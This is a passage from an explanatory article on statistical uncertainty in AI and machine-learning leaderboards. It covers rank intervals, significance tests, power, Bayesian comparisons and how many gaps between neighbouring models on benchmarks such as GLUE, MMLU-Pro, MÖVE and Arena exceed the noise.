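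Williams describes another method, the model confidence set, which identifies the systems that could be the best. It starts with all the systems and tests whether they are equally good. If the test rejects this, the method removes a system and tests the rest again. It stops when the test no longer finds a difference, and the remaining set contains the best system with a stated level of confidence. Contest organizers could announce that set instead of a single winner.

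### Exact ranks that depend on the choice of unit

A rank interval also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 language models on MMLU, using 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. They first counted each combination of a question and a prompt as a separate observation, for a total of 570,000. Every model then had an interval of a single rank, so the order looked exact.

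They then averaged the same scores within each subject and used the 57 subjects as the observations. The intervals now overlapped, and any of three models could have been in fourth place. The 570,000 observations are far from independent, since each question appears 100 times, and the exact order applies only to those questions and prompts. The analysis by subject estimates how the models would rank over other subjects of the same kind.

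With the 100 prompts as the observations, the ranks were nearly exact, and using only 57 prompts hardly changed this. The overlap therefore comes from differences between subjects, not from the smaller number of observations. Some subjects barely separate the models. In 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been among the top three.

Someone who wants to use a model for one new subject needs a different interval, because a model's rank on a single subject varies more than its average rank. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* builds this prediction interval from the rank intervals for the known subjects. With 47 subjects, the interval runs from the 12th of the sorted best possible ranks to the 36th of the sorted worst possible ranks, both counted from the top. It covers the model's true rank on a new subject at least 45% of the time if that subject comes from the same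 population as the known ones. Guaranteeing higher coverage would require a wider interval.

### When is a lead large enough to matter?

With enough data, even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. To keep such a lead from deciding the ranking, the tester can set an indifference margin δ, the smallest difference that matters in practice, and test whether one system is better than another by more than δ instead of by more than zero. This changes only step 1 of the rank-interval algorithm.

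When Neuhof and Benjamini set the margin δ to 2 percentage points on MMLU, the models' rank intervals overlapped even with all 570,000 observations. Many models in the middle of the list differed reliably, but by less than that margin. The margin should come from knowledge of the application. A tester who derives it from the scores has to use separate data for the ranking or split the permitted error rate between choosing the margin and ranking the models.

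An overlap does not prove that two systems are practically equal. That takes an equivalence test like Singh's, with the same kind of margin.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each size of the true gap was before the test. It then uses the results to update the probability of each size. Williams recommends dividing these sizes into three regions: A is better by a meaningful amount, B is better by a meaningful amount, or the two are practically equivalent. The tester accepts a conclusion if its region has a probability of at least 95%, and otherwise leaves the question open.

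Williams applies this to comparing a graph neural network with a language model on mixed Danish–English sentences. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.045, so the network's 3.9-point lead is barely significant. The Bayesian analysis treats the two as practically equivalent if each would win roughly 45% to 55% of the items on which exactly one is right. It gives a 57% probability that the network is meaningfully better, a 43% probability that the two are equivalent, and an almost zero probability that the language model is meaningfully better. None of these probabilities reaches 95%. On Turkish–English items, the probability that the language model is meaningfully better is 99.6%.

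These probabilities are easier to interpret than a p-value, but they depend on the prior and on the width of the region of equivalence. They also do not automatically solve the problem of many comparisons. Williams cites an argument by Gelman and colleagues that false positives are rarely a concern because two systems are hardly ever exactly equal, and adds that the region of equivalence reduces the problem further. But if a tester compares each pair separately and uses a prior that favors no particular gap, the most plausible gap is the observed one, which still includes the leader's luck.

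A prior shared by all the systems can correct for this. Suppose the 20 systems' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their scores have independent standard errors of 1.79 points. True differences then account for only 1/(1 + 1.79²), or 24%, of the variance between scores. A typical leader would score about 3.8 points above the average, and the best estimate of its true lead over the average is 24% of that, or 0.9 points. In practice the tester has to estimate the spread of true accuracies from the same leaderboard, which is difficult with few systems. Williams considers such a joint model worthwhile but leaves it to future work, preferring to compare one reference system with each of the others.

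## How many of the gaps on published leaderboards are larger than the noise?

Most gaps between systems far apart on a leaderboard are larger than the noise, but many gaps between neighbors are not. In recent analyses, the share of neighboring pairs that a test could separate ranged from 3% to 75%. The share depended on the number of test items, how close together the scores were, and how strict the criterion for separation was.

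### GLUE and its successors

In a 2020 survey of language research, Card and colleagues gathered 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, a collection of English tasks that was then one of the main leaderboards. The claims came from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. For each task, they used how often strong systems' answers agreed to estimate the minimum detectable difference, and compared it with the average gain the papers claimed. The last column below shows the result of putting their numbers into the power formula.

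| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed gain | Power for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points | 15% |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points | 19% |
| SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points | 35% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 9,796 | 0.67 points | 0.97 points | 98% |
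| QQP (whether two questions are duplicates) | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points | over 99% |

The figures for MRPC and QQP imply nearly the same discordance rate, about 6%. The minimum detectable difference is 15 times smaller on QQP almost entirely because QQP has 227 times as many items.

Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the past comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. They estimated these figures with a regression because they did not have most of the systems' individual answers.

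Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. On MRPC, an observed gain must be at least about 1.13 points to be significant. If a system's true gain is 0.63 points, any significant gain overstates it by roughly 80% or more.

Machine translation tests had similar limits. Researchers often score translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Card and colleagues estimated that a typical test of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a one-point difference. By the square-root law, detecting a half-point difference with 80% power would take about 9,000 sentences.

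Studies with human raters were smaller still. In 69% of the experiments that Card and colleagues examined from a 2019 conference, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters and 100 items, usually had adequate power only if the systems differed by at least a fifth of the rating scale.

Card and colleagues suggested enlarging or retiring MRPC and SST-2. Developers have since moved to harder tests because models scored almost perfectly on the old ones. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, list many of the successors, including SuperGLUE, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Developers now also test agents on long tasks, as in SWE-bench. Harder tests are not always larger, and many agent tests have fewer items than MRPC.

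### Gaps between language models

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) re-analyzes item-level results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The first part of the analysis compares five models on four tests. Five models form 10 pairs, so there are 40 comparisons across the four tests. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if it is at least 2.80 paired standard errors.

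| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

This criterion is stricter than an ordinary significance test, which requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors. Applied to Kotawala's published figures, an ordinary test would leave between 7 and 11 of the 40 pairs undecided. In one borderline case, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 items, the p-value is 0.049 by the usual approximation and 0.054 by the exact calculation.

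Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro and found four of the nine gaps unresolved. One of these four, a gap of 0.86 points, is about 2.7 standard errors, so it would be significant in an ordinary test.

Analysts who have only average scores tend to find fewer significant differences. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-analyzed the MMLU scores of nine models from the Llama 3 technical report. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points on 14,042 questions, were not significant after a correction for all 36 pairs. Without item-level results, Chandrahas had to treat the scores as independent, and notes that a paired analysis could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. By Wang's rule for typical pairs of models, pairing would halve the variance, which would make all three gaps significant even after the correction.

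### Neighbors on three recent benchmarks

Dalerci and colleagues built MÖVE at Bundesdruckerei, the German government's printing company, to help public agencies choose language models. MÖVE ranks 39 models on German-language tasks. The team computed a 95% interval for each model and counted two models next to each other in the ranking as distinguishable if their intervals did not overlap.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests 13 models on 413 legal research questions and uses McNemar's test to compare models adjacent in the ranking. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares nine models on about 160 accounting tasks and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false differences among those declared significant. This is more lenient than Holm's correction, which limits the chance of even one false difference.

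| Leaderboard | Systems | Neighboring pairs separated | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MÖVE, topic extraction | 39 | 1 of 38 (3%) | Separate intervals do not overlap |
| MÖVE, question answering | 39 | 2 of 38 (5%) | Separate intervals do not overlap |
| MÖVE, summarization | 39 | 7 of 38 (18%) | Separate intervals do not overlap |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 13 | 2 of 12 (17%) | McNemar's test, uncorrected |
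| MMLU-Pro, top ten | 10 | 5 of 9 (56%) | At least 2.80 paired standard errors |
| MMLU, Llama 3 report | 9 | 5 of 8 (63%) | Unpaired test, Holm's correction |
| *APEX-Accounting* | 9 | 6 of 8 (75%) | Paired test, Benjamini–Hochberg correction |

The numbers for MÖVE are low partly because its overlap criterion is strict and partly because the scores are very close together. In question answering, 39 models score between 0.49 and 0.70, so the average gap between neighbors is 0.0055, while a typical interval is 0.028 wide. The top model's interval overlaps those of 15 others there, but in summarization the top model's interval overlaps no other.

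The intervals also depend on how the benchmark weights its datasets. MÖVE weights them equally, regardless of size. Weighting by size would make the intervals 56% to 68% narrower and reduce the top group in question answering from 16 models to four. Dalerci and colleagues accepted the wider intervals to keep the benchmark relevant to its users, since the smaller datasets include those they built for German public administration.

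MÖVE's intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader. Another language model grades some of the answers, and different graders disagreed with each other two to four times as much as one grader disagreed with itself over repeated runs.

*APEX-Accounting* separates more neighboring models than *Legal Research Bench* with fewer than half as many items, probably in part because it gives graded marks. The interval for its closest pair implies a standard error of about 2.0 points. The standard error would be 3.7 points on 160 pass-or-fail tasks if two models got different results on 22% of them, as the two leading models in *Legal Research Bench* did.

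*Legal Research Bench* concludes that its results support tiers rather than a strict order. Only two gaps between adjacent models are significant, those between third and fourth place and between tenth and eleventh, and only the first would remain significant after Holm's correction for 12 tests. But models in the same tier can still clearly differ, even if each is statistically tied with its neighbors. No adjacent models from fourth to tenth place are distinguishable, yet the fourth model passed 31.2% of the questions and the tenth passed 20.8%. That gap would be 3.0 standard errors even if the two models never passed the same question.

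### Near ties under another choice of questions

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests how often closely ranked pairs of models change places when a benchmark keeps only some of its questions. It uses question-by-question results from hundreds of models in five families, such as Llama and Qwen. Some questions favor one family over another even when the models are equally able overall. Zheng and Yang kept the half of the questions that showed this effect least, while preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty. They chose the questions using models from one group of developers and scored models from another group.

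The table covers pairs from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other on the full benchmark. The last column shows the median result for random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on the selected half | Reversed on a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
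| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random halves give a rough estimate of ordinary sampling noise. If the per-item differences between two models have variance σ², their observed gap on n items has a variance of σ²/n around the true gap. The gap on a random half of those items varies around the gap on the full test by

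σ² × (1/(n/2) − 1/n) = σ²/n

Because the two variances are equal, the last column estimates how often the full benchmark puts a near-tied pair in the wrong order, assuming all true gaps in this range were equally plausible beforehand. The estimate runs from 11% to 35% and is highest for WinoGrande, which has only 1,267 items.

The additional reversals on the selected half, 17 to 29 points on four of the benchmarks, come instead from a systematic change in the kind of question, so adding more questions of the original kind would not remove them. No model family gained consistently across benchmarks, so the results do not show that benchmarks generally favor one developer's models.

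### What about 100 items can show

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. A model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Collecting such judgments is laborious, and the final test has only 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of them.

The standard error of that score is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The score is below the estimated human agreement of 77% and hardly distinguishable from guessing. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because one proposal can appear in up to ten pairs.

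Rankings of models on TASTE are even less certain. If two models disagree on 40% of the pairs, the minimum detectable difference is about 18 points, which is larger than the gap between the best model and the human researchers. Baig and colleagues therefore warn that it is hard to draw conclusions from the test about how the models compare.

A similar number of items can be enough to rank two systems when the gap is large and the scores are precise. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests coding agents on 100 expert-written tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but first place is undecided because the paired interval for that gap, from −1.4 to 9.7, includes zero. Opus 5.5's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is clear at 20.8 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 25.3, and it scored higher on 82 of the 100 tasks.

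On some small tests, no two models differ significantly. *CADEngBench* (2026) compares eight models on engineering design. On its physics simulation level, which has the fewest comparable results, none of the 28 pairwise differences is significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

### Leaderboards based on votes

On Arena, visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,526 ± 10 points. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1,522 ± 5 and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,511 ± 6.

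All three models have rank spreads that include first place. Twenty models have rank spreads that reach the top ten, and the model in tenth place could be anywhere from 4th to 21st. Arena derives these ranges from separate intervals, so testing the differences between models directly might narrow them.

If the two leading scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 5.7 points, so the 4-point lead is only 0.7 standard errors. Even if the lead were real, it would be small. According to Arena (2026), the gap on November 22 was 7 points. On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a 7-point gap means the leader would win about 51% of direct comparisons that have a winner.

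Arena had collected more than 9.2 million votes by then, but the precision of a model's score depends mainly on how many of those votes involve that model. The leader, a recent addition, had 4,273, compared with 20,779 for the runner-up. On another Arena leaderboard, the same model has an interval of ±25 points from 605 votes, and the third-placed model has a rank spread from 1st to 11th.

When two models are close, a few votes can decide which ranks first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) re-analyzed older Arena data in which one version of GPT-4 led another. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, reversed their order. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, and such a loss lowers a Bradley–Terry score more than a loss to a strong rival does. The result shows that the gap was tiny, but not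 how often random variation would change the leader, because the researchers looked for the most influential votes.

More votes do not correct a bias in how people vote. According to the *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began in May to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that it had converted into comparisons. The additional votes narrowed the intervals, but they also favored the model on the left and models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model.

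### Medical imaging

Researchers in medical imaging often rely on a very small gap to claim that a new method is better. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. Some of the papers were about classifying images, for example by disease, and others were about segmenting them, which means outlining an organ or tumor. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed earlier ones.

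For each comparison between the two best methods, they estimated the probability that the winner was not really better.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Median gap between methods | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
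| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

A gap of 0.01 in accuracy on 500 images is a lead of five images. Suppose the two methods disagree on 15% of the images, or 75, with the leader right on 40 of them and the other method right on 35. The lead is then 0.6 standard errors, so the ranking has about a 28% chance of being wrong.

Segmentation papers have smaller test sets but lower probabilities of error. They usually report the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the predicted and reference regions on a scale from 0 to 1, so each image provides more information than a right-or-wrong answer would.

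Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that a test set needs about 4,000 images for classification, or 620 for segmentation, for an observed lead of 0.01 to have less than a 5% probability of being false. These sizes are at least eight times the median for classification and ten times the median for segmentation. A classification test would need about 12,000 images to detect a true lead of 0.01 with 80% power, assuming a discordance rate of 15%.

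The 86% includes claims that are probably true, such as one with a 6% probability of being false, so it is not the share of claims that are false. The calculation uses a prior that favors no particular gap, so its results are close to one-sided p-values. Because the papers rarely reported how often methods agreed, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other datasets, and the conclusions held when they assumed more or less agreement. More than half of the classification papers exceed even the 30% threshold, which is stronger evidence than the 86% that the field's test sets are too small for its claims.

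### Predicting the properties of molecules

Chemists often rank prediction methods by RMSE on test sets that are even smaller. *Training a force field for proteins and small molecules from scratch* (2026) tests predictions of binding strength on 12 to 42 molecules per protein. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard error of an RMSE is 20% of its value for 12 molecules and 11% for 42. The paper pools the results across proteins and reports bootstrap intervals.

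*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) computes RMSE on 150 molecules and identifies the choice of molecules as a source of uncertainty. If errors are normally distributed, the standard error of an RMSE on a test of that size is about 6% of its value. If two models' predictions typically differ by half of the RMSE, one model's RMSE must be about 8% lower than the other's for the difference to be significant. This threshold does not include a correction for multiple comparisons, and neither do the paper's intervals.

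*In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) measures the same kind of uncertainty for correlations between predicted and actual values. With 150 test molecules, the median width of the 95% intervals ranged from 13 to 30 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the property. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points as noise. A larger drop was still clear when the researchers hid more of the information about the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation on one property fell from 72 (interval 62 to 81) to 35 (interval 22 to 48).

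Some significance tests in this field do not account for the choice of test molecules. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) ranks methods by RMSE on the 30 MoleculeACE datasets. To decide which methods tie for first place on a dataset, it compares five training runs on the same test molecules. The paper notes that this measures randomness in the models, not the uncertainty from choosing other test molecules.

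The paper also compares the methods' average ranks across datasets, which accounts for more of the uncertainty because each dataset has its own test molecules.

### Prizes, publications and purchases

A gap within the noise can have large consequences when a rule depends on who comes first. The Netflix Prize paid $1 million to one of two teams that its test could not distinguish. In research, a small lead can help a paper get published. The MICCAI papers had passed a review that accepted about 30% of submissions. Over 80% of them printed the best result in bold, although few had tested whether the lead was significant. If reviewers favor papers that report a lead, the published leads will be too large on average, for the same reason that the top score on a leaderboard is too high.

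People who choose a model by its rank may pay more for a difference that does not exist. On Arena's text leaderboard of November 22, the models in 7th to 10th place scored between 1,501 and 1,503 points, but their median cost per task ranged from $0.06 to $0.46. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that agencies use other criteria, such as energy use and transparency, to choose among the 16 models that lead in question answering.

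### How developers report uncertainty

Reporting practice varies widely. The most complete reports allow readers to check every pair. *Decision Models* (2026) compares 11 configurations on 1,000 cases and publishes a table of all 55 pairs, with the four counts needed for McNemar's test and a paired interval. Two of its comparisons show why the counts are useful:

| First system's lead | Only the first right | Only the second right | 95% interval |
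|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 21 | 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 1.5 points | 43 | 28 | −0.2 to 3.0 |

The leads are identical, but only the first is significant, because those two systems disagree on far fewer cases.

Other reports group systems that the data cannot separate. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which ranks systems that identify a word's meaning in context, gives bootstrap intervals and rank ranges based on 4,861 items. It uses paired tests for close comparisons and presents the top systems as a group instead of naming a winner. *Deep Learning Foundation Models from Classical Molecular Descriptors* (2025) marks every model whose RMSE is statistically indistinguishable from the best.

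Large public leaderboards more often publish an interval for each model. Arena does this, and Epoch AI gives lower and upper confidence limits in the data for its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Readers still need the underlying results to calculate the uncertainty of a difference between two models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its votes.

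When item-level results are public, software makes the calculations easy. Chandrahas released a tool that takes a table of these results and returns paired intervals, significance tests and corrections for multiple comparisons.

### The gaps that survive

Counting only neighbors makes leaderboards look less reliable than they are. A ranking of 39 models has 741 pairs, but only 38 are neighbors, and those include most of the closest pairs. Adding more models also tends to bring neighbors' scores closer together, so the test can separate a smaller share of them even though it is as precise as before.

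Comparisons between models that are further apart are much more reliable. In *APEX-Accounting*, 34 of the 36 gaps were significant, including every gap between models at least two places apart. Zheng and Yang found that only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order on their selected questions, compared with up to 47% of the near ties. The correlation between rankings on the full and reduced benchmarks was 0.90 to 0.95.

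Agreement across benchmarks can also establish a lead that no single test could. If one system leads another by one standard error on each of nine independent, equally precise tests, its average lead is three times the standard error of that average. But the tests have to measure something in common. In MÖVE, different models lead in different tasks. When Dalerci and colleagues removed the datasets they had built themselves, 31% of the models moved by at least five places in the summarization ranking, and 41% did in question answering.

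Even a large gap can depend on the choice of subjects. On MMLU-Pro, the models in fourth and fifth place are 6.6 points apart, and by Kotawala's criterion, 432 independent questions would be enough to resolve that gap. But the lead varies strongly between the benchmark's 14 subjects, and accounting for this raises Kotawala's estimate to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark. The gap is still about 2.6 standard errors, so it would pass an ordinary significance test, but by a much smaller margin than its size suggests. The same adjustment raises the number of unresolved gaps between adjacent models in the top ten from four to six of nine.
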